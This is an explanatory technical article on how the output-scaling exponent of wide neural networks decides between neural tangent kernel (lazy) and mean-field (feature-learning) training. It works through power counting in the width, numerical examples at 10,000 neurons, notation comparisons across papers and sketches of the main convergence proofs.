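# How the width-scaling exponent of a neural network decides between kernel and mean-field behaviour

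## Wide networks, kernels and particles: the background

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. The simplest useful kind has one hidden layer of N neurons, where N is the width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. A final weighted sum combines the N results into an output. A sum of more terms tends to be larger, so comparing networks of different widths requires deciding how much to shrink the final sum as N grows. The usual rule multiplies it by N to the power −α, where α is the width-scaling exponent.

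The width-scaling exponent α determines how a very wide network learns. At α = 1/2, each hidden neuron barely changes during training, and the network reduces to a kernel method, a classical statistical technique that uses features chosen in advance. At α = 1, the neurons change by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the mathematics that describes them comes from the physics of interacting particles.

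### The network and its training

Written out, the model is

f(x) = N^(−α) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Here x is an input vector with d entries, w_i holds the d input weights of neuron i, a_i is that neuron's single output weight, and σ is the activation function, such as tanh or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Before training, one draws each pair (a_i, w_i) independently of the others from a distribution that does not depend on N and gives a_i mean zero. *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2020) uses the same set-up in different notation, with the exponent ranging from 1/2 to 1.

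Given n examples (x_j, y_j), the squared loss measures the misfit:

L = (1/2n) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The stochastic version estimates that direction from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. For proofs it is often easier to let the steps become infinitely small, which gives gradient flow:

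dθ/dt = −η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together. The learning rate survives as an overall speed, and it may depend on N. Continuous-time equations do not always describe a practical algorithm, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, caution, but they judge the match for gradient descent to be often good at reasonable step sizes.

### What an infinite-width limit is

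An infinite-width limit describes the behaviour that finite networks approach in training as their width N grows, with the data, the activation function and the distribution of initial weights held fixed. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) illustrate this at α = 1 in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and plotted histograms of the trained output weights. The three widest networks gave nearly identical histograms.

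Treating a network as infinitely wide is like treating a litre of gas as if it held infinitely many molecules, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list both as simplifying limits in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The analogy also gives a reason not to expect sharp boundaries between training regimes in real networks. The Ising model, a standard simple model of a magnet, has no true phase transition at finite size. For the same reason, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) take the width to infinity before separating training regimes in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*.

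The exponent α only has meaning for a sequence of networks, because it fixes the rule for going from one network to a wider one. In a single network with 10,000 neurons, N^(−1/2) is 0.01 and N^(−1) is 0.0001. Both are just constants, and rescaling the a_i and their learning rate converts a network with one factor exactly into a network with the other.

Two theorems of elementary probability explain why 1/2 and 1 are the natural values of the exponent α. At the start of training, the terms a_i σ(w_i·x) are independent random numbers with the same distribution and mean zero. Suppose each has a typical size of 1. With N = 10,000 terms, the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √N = 100. Dividing the sum by √N leaves a number of order 1, and by the central limit theorem its distribution is approximately Gaussian (a bell curve) when N is large. Dividing by N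 leaves about 0.01, and this shrinks to zero as N grows because, by the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches their mean. Yu and Spiliopoulos give one formula for both cases: as N grows, N^(α−1/2) f(x) converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance equal to the average of a²σ(w·x)² over the initial distribution. An infinitely wide network therefore starts from a random function at α = 1/2 and from zero at any larger exponent.

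The network outputs zero before training because its terms cancel. Gradient descent then changes the terms in a common direction, so the N changes add up to order N times the size of each one. The size of the change each term needs to produce a given change in the output depends on α.

### The neural tangent kernel

Under gradient flow the change in the output follows from the chain rule. Number the individual weights θ_p. Then

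df(x)/dt = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (dθ_p/dt)

dθ_p/dt = −(η/n) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j) ∂f(x_j)/∂θ_p

df(x)/dt = −(η/n) Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j).

The first line is the chain rule, the second is gradient flow for the squared loss, and the third substitutes one into the other. The new symbol is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p).

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at two inputs, x and x′. It measures how strongly an error at x′ moves the prediction at x during training. If the two gradients are orthogonal, correcting one prediction does not change the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel and its name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

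The last of the three lines is exact. It holds at any width and any exponent, and there is nothing "linear" or "lazy" about it yet. The difficulty is that Θ depends on the weights, so in general it changes while they train. For the one-hidden-layer network the derivatives are easy to take:

Θ(x, x′) = N^(−2α) Σ_i [σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x′) + a_i² σ′(w_i·x) σ′(w_i·x′) x·x′].

The first product comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. At α = 1/2 the prefactor is 1/N, so the kernel is an average over neurons. The central limit theorem applies to the output at this exponent, and the law of large numbers applies to the kernel. The initial function therefore stays random, while the initial kernel approaches a fixed, computable one. At other exponents an extra power of N remains, and the learning rate has to compensate for it. Whether the kernel then stays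 at its initial value during training depends on the regime.

### Kernel regression

If Θ does stay put, training becomes kernel regression, a method far older than the NTK. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. One first picks a kernel K(x, x′), a symmetric function that assigns a similarity score to every pair of inputs; a popular choice is exp(−|x − x′|²), which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant points. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities,

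f(x) = Σ_j c_j K(x, x_j),

and fitting the data means solving n linear equations for the n coefficients c_j, so that f(x_j) = y_j at every training point. There are no local minima to get stuck in.

Every such kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), and kernel regression is ordinary linear regression on the features Φ(x). The weakness is that Φ must be chosen before seeing any labels. For the NTK, the features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their random initial values, so the initialization determines Φ.

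With Θ constant, the equation for the output is linear and Jacot and colleagues solve it outright. Collect the errors f(x_j) − y_j in a vector r and the kernel values Θ(x_j, x_k) in an n-by-n matrix, also written Θ. Then

r(t) = exp(−ηΘt/n) r(0).

Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ, the error decays like e^(−ηλt/n). If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero, and the trained network equals its initial random function plus a kernel regression on that function's errors. The error shrinks fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow directions may contain mostly noise.

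### Neurons as particles

The other limit starts from the observation that the order of the neurons is irrelevant. Swap neurons 3 and 17 and the function is the same. All that matters is how many neurons sit where in the space of possible weights (a, w), and the empirical measure records exactly that. It places a mass of 1/N at the position (a_i, w_i) of each neuron. Call it ρ. At α = 1 the output is an average over ρ,

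f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dρ(a, w),

and the width has dropped out of the formula. A network with infinitely many neurons is simply a smooth ρ. For other exponents the same integral carries a factor N^(1−α), which grows with N when α is below 1.

Now take gradient flow for a single neuron, with θ_i = (a_i, w_i):

dθ_i/dt = −(η N^(−α)/n) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j) g(x_j; θ_i),

where g(x; θ_i) is the gradient of a_i σ(w_i·x) with respect to that neuron's own weights. The other N − 1 neurons enter only through the errors f(x_j) − y_j, which are common to all. Two neurons at the same position would therefore move identically. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, express this by saying that one velocity field carries every particle. They also multiply the gradient by the number of particles, which amounts to giving each a mass of 1/N and keeps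 the speeds from vanishing as the crowd grows.

Expanding the square in the loss turns the common error into forces between pairs. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the expected squared error at α = 1 as a constant plus

(2/N) Σ_i V(θ_i) + (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_k U(θ_i, θ_k).

V is low where a neuron's output correlates with the labels, so it pulls neurons towards useful positions. U is the average product of two neurons' outputs. It is large when both compute nearly the same thing, so it pushes duplicates apart. The error is non-convex as a function of the individual weights, but convex as a function of ρ, like a single bowl. This convexity does not guarantee that training succeeds. Mei and colleagues point out that particles must move continuously, so they may be unable to follow a downhill path through the space of all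 distributions.

The name "mean field" for this regime comes from physics and can be misleading. In the textbook treatment of a magnet, the mean-field approximation replaces the neighbours of each atom by their average effect. This ignores correlations and can be very inaccurate for short-range forces. The network is closer to an idealised magnet in which every atom interacts weakly with every other. Each pair of neurons interacts with a strength of order 1/N, so random deviations average out and the mean-field description becomes exact as N goes to infinity. Some authors also use the term more broadly. In Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the chapter on infinite-width mean-field limits also covers the kernel limit. Work on the scaling exponent generally reserves the term for α = 1.

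### Two limits from 2018

Both theories date from 2018. Jacot and colleagues studied deep networks. Earlier work had shown that a wide network with random weights is a Gaussian random function, and they asked how training changes it. They divided by the square root of the width at every layer and found the fixed kernel. Four groups working in parallel developed the particle picture for networks with one hidden layer and an output scaled by 1/N. Mei and colleagues posted their paper in April 2018. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, Chizat and Bach, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), with *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, followed in May. The groups emphasized different questions. Chizat and Bach, for instance, asked when training reaches a global minimum, while Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also worked out how far a finite network deviates from the limit.

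At first, the work on kernel limits and the work on mean-field limits seemed to describe different things. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that the kernel behaviour, which they named lazy training, depends less on having many parameters than on an often unnoticed choice of output scale. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, placed both limits in one family indexed by exponents.

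The choice of exponent matters because networks learn features only in the mean-field limit, where a feature is a hidden neuron's response to the inputs. In the kernel limit the change in each neuron's weighted input shrinks like N^(−1/2), as Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, so an infinitely wide network ends training with the hidden responses it began with. This can hurt performance. When they widened an image classifier from width 64 under two rules that agree at that width, the test loss rose with width under the kernel rule and fell under the maximal update parameterisation, which extends the α = 1 scaling to deep networks.

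Still, α = 1 permits feature learning but does not ensure that the features are good. In *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023) write that kernel behaviour "systematically occurs" with the factor 1/√N, while feature learning "can arise" with 1/N. They also note that fast convergence to a global minimum has been proved in the kernel limit, while comparable guarantees for networks that learn features were still a research topic when they wrote.

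### Translating the notation

The literature has no agreed symbol for the exponent, and α appears in almost every paper with a different meaning. Golikov uses no explicit output factor and instead scales the initial weights by a power of the width. For his activation function, leaky ReLU, this is equivalent to using an output factor once the learning rates are adjusted to match. Luo and colleagues divide by a factor α and define a separate exponent γ, which equals the exponent here if the size of the initial weights does not depend on N.

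| Source | Width | Output factor | Relation to the exponent α used here | Meaning of "α" in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Spiliopoulos | N | N^(−γ) | γ = α | learning rate |
| Golikov | d | d^(q_σ), through the initial weights | q_σ = −α | slope of the activation for negative inputs |
| Chizat and colleagues | m | multiply by α(m) | factor = N^(−α) | the factor |
| Luo and colleagues | m | divide by α | divisor = N^α | the divisor |
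| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | N | 1/N | α = 1 throughout | learning rate |
| Atanasov and colleagues | N | α/√N | extra factor = N^(1/2−α) | a factor on top of 1/√N |

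## How the exponent fixes what moves during training

Suppose training has to raise a network's output on some input by 1. Gradient descent changes the N contributions a_i σ(w_i·x) in a common direction, so each must change by about N^(α−1). These changes add up to about N^α, which the output factor N^(−α) scales to 1. Simon and colleagues describe this as compensation, because the weights must move further when the output factor is smaller.

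The full calculation needs little more than this. It tracks powers of N and leaves out constants, so it is a heuristic, not a proof. Hanin (2026) does this calculation in *Neural Networks*, a primer for mathematicians, with an output factor 1/(γ√N), which matches the notation here when γ = N^(α−1/2).

### Counting powers of N

Take initial weights and labels of order one and a fixed set of examples, and let ~ mean "grows or shrinks like". By the central limit theorem, the initial output has size

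f ~ N^(−α) · N^(1/2) = N^(1/2−α).

The NTK is N^(−2α) times a sum of N terms. When the two inputs coincide these terms are squares, so they add up without cancelling:

Θ ~ N^(−2α) · N = N^(1−2α).

The output changes at a speed given by the learning rate, times the kernel, times the errors. The errors are of order one as long as the initial output is not large, which gives

df/dt ~ η N^(1−2α).

For the output to change by order one in a time of order one, the learning rate must therefore scale as

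η ~ N^(2α−1).

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, imposes the same condition by requiring the learning rate times the NTK to be of order one. A network that meets this condition can learn even if its initial output is tiny.

The gradient for a single neuron contains just one factor N^(−α), so its weights move at speed

dθ_i/dt ~ η N^(−α) ~ N^(2α−1) · N^(−α) = N^(α−1).

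The ratio of the neuron's speed to the output's speed is N^(−α)/N^(1−2α), which is again N^(α−1) and does not depend on the learning rate η. If the input and output weights share one learning rate, raising it speeds up the weights and the output by the same factor, so the weights still move the same distance for each unit of change in the output.

This description holds beyond the first moments of training only if the kernel stays near its initial value. Hanin sketches the argument for α = 1/2, and it extends to other exponents. No term of the output contains the weights of two different neurons, so the output's matrix of second derivatives splits into one block per neuron, each of size N^(−α). The weights of all the neurons together move a distance of √N · N^(α−1) = N^(α−1/2). Multiplying the two shows that the gradient of the output changes by at most about N^(−1/2). The gradient's length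 is the square root of the NTK, N^(1/2−α), so the relative change is N^(α−1). Below α = 1 this tends to zero as N grows, and the description is consistent. The weights hardly move, so the kernel hardly changes. The errors therefore decay exponentially (if the kernel matrix has only positive eigenvalues), which keeps the total movement of each neuron small.

The kernel changes less than the weights do. If the output weights start from a distribution symmetric about zero, the first-order effect of weight movement on the kernel has opposite signs for neurons with positive and negative a_i. These effects cancel in the average over neurons, leaving a change of order N^(−2(1−α)), the square of the weight movement. Yaida finds this power for networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, writing it as 1/N^(1−s) with s = 2α − 1.

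### What happens at each exponent

Below α = 1/2, the initial output diverges as the width N grows, so training must first remove a huge random function. Under the squared loss with a fixed kernel, this function decays exponentially, so removing it takes time proportional to log N. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the scaling set below the kernel end of the range. The initial outputs diverged, and gradient descent took longer to correct them in wider networks.

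At α = 1/2, the initial output is random and of order one, the learning rate does not need to scale with N, and each neuron's weights move by order N^(−1/2). This movement goes to zero as N goes to infinity, but the output still changes because the small contributions from all N neurons add up.

When the exponent α is between 1/2 and 1, the initial output goes to zero as width grows but the weights still stay at their initial values, so the limit is a kernel method that starts from zero. Yu and Spiliopoulos prove this for smooth, bounded activations. Starting from zero doesn't hurt training, because the initial error f − y is then −y, which is just as good a training signal. It also removes the randomness of the limit. Golikov compared α = 1/2 with α = 3/4 by training on 1,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, starting from a network of width 128 and widening it under each rule. The limiting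 classifier depended on the random initial weights at 1/2 but not at 3/4.

At α = 1 the weights move by order one. The estimate gives the right power of N, but the initial kernel no longer predicts the rest of training, so one has to follow the distribution of neurons instead. In *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) derive this exponent from three conditions. The inputs to the hidden neurons must be finite at the start, and both the predictions and the hidden features must change in a time of order one. Only the equivalent of α = 1 satisfies all three, and smaller exponents give kernel behaviour.

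Above α = 1, the formula N^(α−1) grows with width. But the formula assumes a roughly constant kernel, which cannot hold if the weights move without bound, so it breaks down and the outcome depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale. In Karkada's convolutional network, scalings beyond this boundary produced outputs of reasonable size at first, but training then became unstable.

### An example with 10,000 neurons

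Putting N = 10,000 into the formulas, with every constant set to 1, gives these sizes:

| Quantity | Power of N | α = 1/2 | α = 3/4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1/2 − α | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| NTK before training | 1 − 2α | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate η | 2α − 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each neuron's weights | α − 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative change of the NTK | 2α − 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

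One can check the α = 3/4 column by hand. If 10,000 contributions each change by 0.1 in the same direction, their sum changes by 1,000. The output factor is 10,000^(−3/4) = 0.001, so the output changes by 1, as it should.

The initial weights have size 1, so at α = 3/4 they move by about a tenth of their size, ten times as much as at α = 1/2. It would be odd to call such a network frozen, even though its kernel changes by only about one per cent. Reducing the weight movement to one per cent at α = 3/4 requires 100 million neurons.

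Karkada tested these powers by training three-layer linear networks (networks without an activation function) of many widths on Gaussian data. For each exponent, he plotted the size of the change in the hidden responses against width on logarithmic axes and measured the slope. Averaged over 20 networks and 50 training examples, the slopes matched the predictions. The measurements cover a single gradient step, so they test the scaling near initialisation, not the outcome of training.

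### How wide the transition is

In theorems about infinite width, every α below 1 gives kernel behaviour, however close it is to 1. This can be badly misleading for networks that anyone could build. At α = 0.9, each neuron moves by N^(−0.1), where N is the width. This movement is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.4 at 10,000, and reaches 0.01 only at 10^20.

The range of exponents that behave much like α = 1 does shrink with width, but only logarithmically. Set 1 − α = c/log N, with the natural logarithm and a fixed number c. The movement is then

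N^(α−1) = N^(−c/log N) = e^(−c),

which does not depend on N. For example, the weights move by at least a tenth of the mean-field amount for all exponents from 0.75 to 1 at N = 10,000, and from 0.875 to 1 at N = 100 million. Squaring the width halves the range. Karkada makes the same distinction: behaviour changes smoothly with the exponent at any finite width, and only the limit has a jump, where the relative change in the hidden responses is zero for every exponent short of the feature-learning end.

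When 1 − α = c/log N, the output factor N^(−α) equals e^c/N, which is the mean-field factor 1/N times a constant. For a general multiplier A, the factor A/N gives a kernel of order A²/N, a learning rate of order N/A² and a weight movement of order 1/A. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, use this multiplier to study the crossover between mean-field and kernel behaviour. They first let N go to infinity, which gives mean-field dynamics for each fixed A, and then let A go to infinity, which gives the kernel limit. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the output factor 1/(γN) for deep networks, with 1/γ in the role of A. These networks still learn features at infinite width for any fixed γ, and they approach the kernel limit as γ goes to zero.

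Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the effect of the multiplier A. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a network of three on two-dimensional inputs. With A = 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. The formula 1/A gives a movement of about 0.03. With A = 0.1, the weights grew considerably and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. Both runs used the same width, so the difference came from A alone.

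Constants and exponents are therefore easy to confuse, and Karkada warns against experiments that fix a constant factor and then vary the width. For example, the output factor 1/(10√N) equals N^(−1) at N = 100, N^(−3/4) at N = 10,000, and N^(−0.625) at N = 100 million. Someone who widens a network under this rule may believe that the training regime is constant when the network is moving towards kernel behaviour. Pehlevan and Bordelon avoid this confusion by writing γ = γ0 N^d, where the exponent d equals α − 1/2 and the constant γ0 adjusts the amount of feature learning at a given exponent. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) separates the two in the same way for networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual way of computing weight updates.

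### Continuous time and actual training steps

Real training takes discrete steps, and papers that look contradictory about the learning rate often just count time differently. Yu and Spiliopoulos count N steps of stochastic gradient descent as one unit of time and give each step a learning rate of order N^(−2(1−α)). Over one unit of time this adds up to

N · N^(−2(1−α)) = N^(2α−1),

which is the η of the continuous-time calculation. With 10,000 neurons and α = 3/4, there are 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, and their total is 100, as in the table.

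Each of these steps changes the output by only about 1/N, so the path becomes smooth as the network widens. One unit of time also includes N random draws of training examples, so the sampling noise averages out in the limit.

The alternative is to take a fixed number of steps, each with the full rate N^(2α−1), so that a single step changes the output by order one. *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) uses this convention, and its limits remain discrete and depend on which examples gradient descent draws. The total weight movement is N^(α−1) under either convention, so at α = 1 one paper can use a constant learning rate and another a rate proportional to N without contradiction.

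### Moving the output factor into the weights

Many programs for training networks have no explicit output factor. They use small initial output weights instead. The two set-ups are equivalent for every activation function, but only if the learning rate of the output weights changes too. Define b_i = N^(−α) a_i, so that

f(x) = Σ_i b_i σ(w_i·x),

with b_i initially of size N^(−α). By the chain rule, ∂L/∂a_i = N^(−α) ∂L/∂b_i. The old update for a_i therefore becomes

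db_i/dt = N^(−α) da_i/dt = −η N^(−2α) ∂L/∂b_i.

The input weights keep the rate η ~ N^(2α−1), while the output weights now need the rate η N^(−2α) ~ 1/N. With these two rates, the new network computes the same function as the old one at every moment of training. Nothing in the argument touches the inside of σ, so it works for tanh as well as for ReLU. (Shifting a factor from the output weights to the input weights does pass through σ, and it needs a homogeneous activation.)

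*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger et al., 2019) states the two limits in terms of the last layer's weights, which scale as N^(−1/2) for the kernel limit and as N^(−1) for the mean-field limit. Which behaviour occurs also depends on the learning rates. Suppose the output weights start at size 1/N, as in the mean-field case, and all weights share one learning rate. The output weights alone contribute a kernel of order N, so the shared rate must be of order 1/N to keep the output's rate of change from growing with N. The gradient for an input weight contains a factor b_i ~ 1/N, so the input weights move by only about 1/N², or 10^(−8) with 10,000 neurons. The initial function is exactly that of the mean-field network, but the hidden neurons barely move, even less than at α = 1/2, and training amounts to a linear regression on random features.

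Golikov considers the opposite mismatch, in which the output weights have size N^(−1/2), as in the kernel limit, but the learning rate corresponds to η ~ N^(1/2) when the factor is explicit. Each neuron then moves by N^(1/2) · N^(−1/2) = 1, so features change, but the output moves by order √N per step and diverges. This divergence is less of a problem for a classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, because the predicted class depends only on the output's sign and the distribution of the rescaled weights still has a sensible limit. He finds nearly the same limiting behaviour under a common default, in which the output weights start at N^(−1/2) and the learning rates do not depend on width.

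If the learning rate is free to scale as η ~ N^q, Golikov's conditions become simple equations in α and q:

- The initial output is of order one if α = 1/2.
- The output changes at a speed of order one if q = 2α − 1.
- The weights, and with them the kernel, move by order one if q = α.

Ordinary networks of moderate width appear to have all of these properties at once, but no pair of exponents satisfies all three equations. The movement of the weights vanishes in the kernel limit (α = 1/2, q = 0), and the initial output vanishes in the mean-field limit (α = 1, q = 1).

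## Exponent one half: proofs that training becomes a kernel method

The counting argument for α = 1/2 assumes that the kernel barely changes and then checks that this is consistent. A proof has to control every weight throughout training, even though each neuron's movement depends on the errors of the whole network. Three proofs from 2018 and 2019 do this in quite different ways but reach the same description. Before training, the outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The NTK is a fixed matrix Θ∞, both at the start and during training, so the vector r of training errors obeys the linear equation dr/dt = −(η/n) Θ∞ r.

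### The limiting kernel and the trained function

With one hidden layer, the law of large numbers turns the NTK into an average over the initial distribution of a single neuron:

Θ∞(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)] + E[a² σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)] x·x′.

Jacot and colleagues prove convergence for any fixed depth, and they build the kernel up layer by layer. Leaving out biases, the rule is

Θ_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = Θ_ℓ(x, x′) S′_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) + S_(ℓ+1)(x, x′).

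Here S is the average of σ(u)σ(u′) over the Gaussian inputs u and u′ that a neuron receives for x and x′, and S′ is the same average with the derivative σ′ in place of σ. The S term comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it. The kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels.

Because the equation for the errors is linear, a Gaussian output stays Gaussian throughout training. If the kernel matrix is invertible, the mean of the trained function is exactly kernel regression with the NTK. The random part vanishes only at the training inputs, so networks with different random seeds still give different outputs on new inputs.

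The Gaussian limit of the untrained network is the oldest part of this picture, and recent work measures how fast finite networks approach it. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) studies untrained networks whose weights need not be Gaussian, provided that enough of their moments are finite. For a single input, the distance between the output's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most of order N^(−1/2), where N is the width. For several inputs, the same rate holds under extra conditions for the convex distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same convex set. At a width of 10,000, the bound is 0.01 times a constant that the paper gives explicitly. In some special cases, including several with Gaussian weights, the bound improves to order 1/N. The depth may grow with the width, but no faster than the cube root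 of log N.

### A proof at finite width, step by step

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) give the most concrete version of the argument in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They study one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with the output factor 1/√N. The output weights are fixed random signs, +1 or −1, so only the input weights train. The n inputs have length 1 and the labels are bounded. The loss sums over the examples instead of averaging, which removes the 1/n from the equation for the errors.

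For this network, the kernel's entry for inputs x_i and x_j is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix, λ0, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.

**Concentration at initialisation.** Each kernel entry is an average over N independent neurons, so it is close to its expected value. Once N exceeds a constant times (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the whole matrix is within λ0/4 of its limit and its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ0/4. This comparison covers only the training inputs. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) requires the finite-width kernel to match its limit over a grid of inputs, to within an error of order √(log N/N).

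**Kernel stability.** The kernel can change only if neurons switch on or off. If no neuron moves further than R, a neuron can switch for input x only if its initial w·x was within R of zero. Since w·x is a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. With R = 0.01, the expected share of neurons that could switch for any given input is below one per cent. Adding up the possible changes in all n² entries shows that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2 if R is at most a small constant times δλ0/n².

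**Decay of the loss and movement of the weights.** As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ0 t). A neuron's speed is at most √(n/N) times the length of the error vector. This length also decays exponentially, so the speed has a finite integral over all time. The total distance that a neuron travels is at most of order

√n · |r(0)| / (λ0 √N).

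**Closing the loop.** Kernel stability assumes small movement, and the bound on movement assumes a stable kernel, which looks circular. The way out is to consider the first moment at which some neuron reaches distance R. Up to that moment the kernel was stable, so the bound on movement applies. If that bound is smaller than R, the neuron cannot have reached R, and there is no such moment. Since |r(0)|² is at most of order n/δ with high probability, the condition is

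n / (λ0 √(δN)) < c δλ0/n²,

where c is a constant. Solving for N gives a width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

At this width, the training error goes to zero at rate λ0 with probability at least 1 − δ. The result also holds for discrete gradient descent with step sizes up to order λ0/n², and for gradient flow on both layers if the width is larger by a logarithmic factor.

### Two proofs that take the width to infinity

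Jacot and colleagues work with gradient flow and send the widths of the hidden layers to infinity one after another, starting with the layer nearest the input. This makes the proof much simpler, because each layer can treat the layers below it as already having their limiting kernel. To show that the weights stay put, they track a single quantity A(t), which adds the movement of a neuron's weights and activation to their initial sizes. It satisfies

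A(t) ≤ A(0) exp( (C/√N) ∫ |error| ds ),

with the integral running from 0 to t. For any fixed training time the exponent vanishes as N grows, so A(t) stays at A(0) and nothing moves. If C times the integral is 10, for instance, A can grow by at most 11 per cent at a width of 10,000 and by one per cent at a width of a million.

The theorem covers any finite training time T but not infinite time, because the proof assumes only that the integral of the error up to T stays bounded. Du and colleagues remove the time limit by using the positive eigenvalue, which makes the error decay exponentially, so the integral stays finite however long training lasts.

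Neither of these proofs covers stochastic gradient descent. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Neural Networks with the Xavier Initialization*, take this algorithm as their starting point. They train both layers of a network with one hidden layer and the factor 1/√N. They count time as Yu and Spiliopoulos do, with N steps at a learning rate of order 1/N in each unit, which gives these sizes:

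| | One step | One unit of time (N steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| Change in the output | N^(−1) | 1 |
| Error from linearising the network | N^(−3/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| Noise from random examples | N^(−1) | N^(−1/2) |

The noise has independent signs from step to step, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos then prove that the output and the empirical measure of the neurons converge jointly. In the limit, the output follows what they call a random equation, a linear differential equation whose only randomness is its Gaussian starting point. The empirical measure stays at its initial value throughout training.

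At α = 1/2, the output of a network can change even when the limiting distribution of its neurons does not. The output equals √N times an integral over the empirical measure, so a shift in the measure of order 1/√N changes the output by order one, even though the shift vanishes in the limit. At α = 1 the factor √N is missing, so the output can change only if the measure does.

| | Jacot and colleagues | Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | Du and colleagues |
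|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | any fixed number | one | one |
| Algorithm | gradient flow | stochastic gradient descent | gradient flow and gradient descent |
| Activation | smooth | smooth and bounded | ReLU |
| Width | infinite, one layer at a time | infinite | finite, with an explicit bound |
| Training time | finite | finite | unlimited |

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that if the kernel matrix is positive definite, the training error in their limiting equation goes to zero as time goes to infinity. They take the width to infinity before the time, so their result does not guarantee that any particular finite network will fit its data. The bound of Du and colleagues provides that guarantee.

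### How wide the network must be

For n = 1,000 examples, the n⁶ factor in the original bound is already 10^18, and dividing by λ0⁴ and δ³, both below 1, makes the bound larger still. With inputs of length 1, the diagonal entries of the limiting kernel matrix are 1/2, so λ0 is at most 1/2 and is often far smaller. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected that better ones would reduce the width. They also pointed to an earlier result that with about n/d neurons, where d is the input dimension, every differentiable local minimum of the loss is global. That result suggests that the bound might be much larger than necessary, though it does not prove that gradient descent finds such a minimum.

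*Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) later reduced the required width to order n². *MLPs at the EOC* (2025) cites a subquadratic bound for shallow networks and a convergence proof for deep ReLU networks whose widths are linear in n. The best exponent of n has therefore fallen from six to about one, although these theorems cover different networks and their bounds also include factors other than the power of n.

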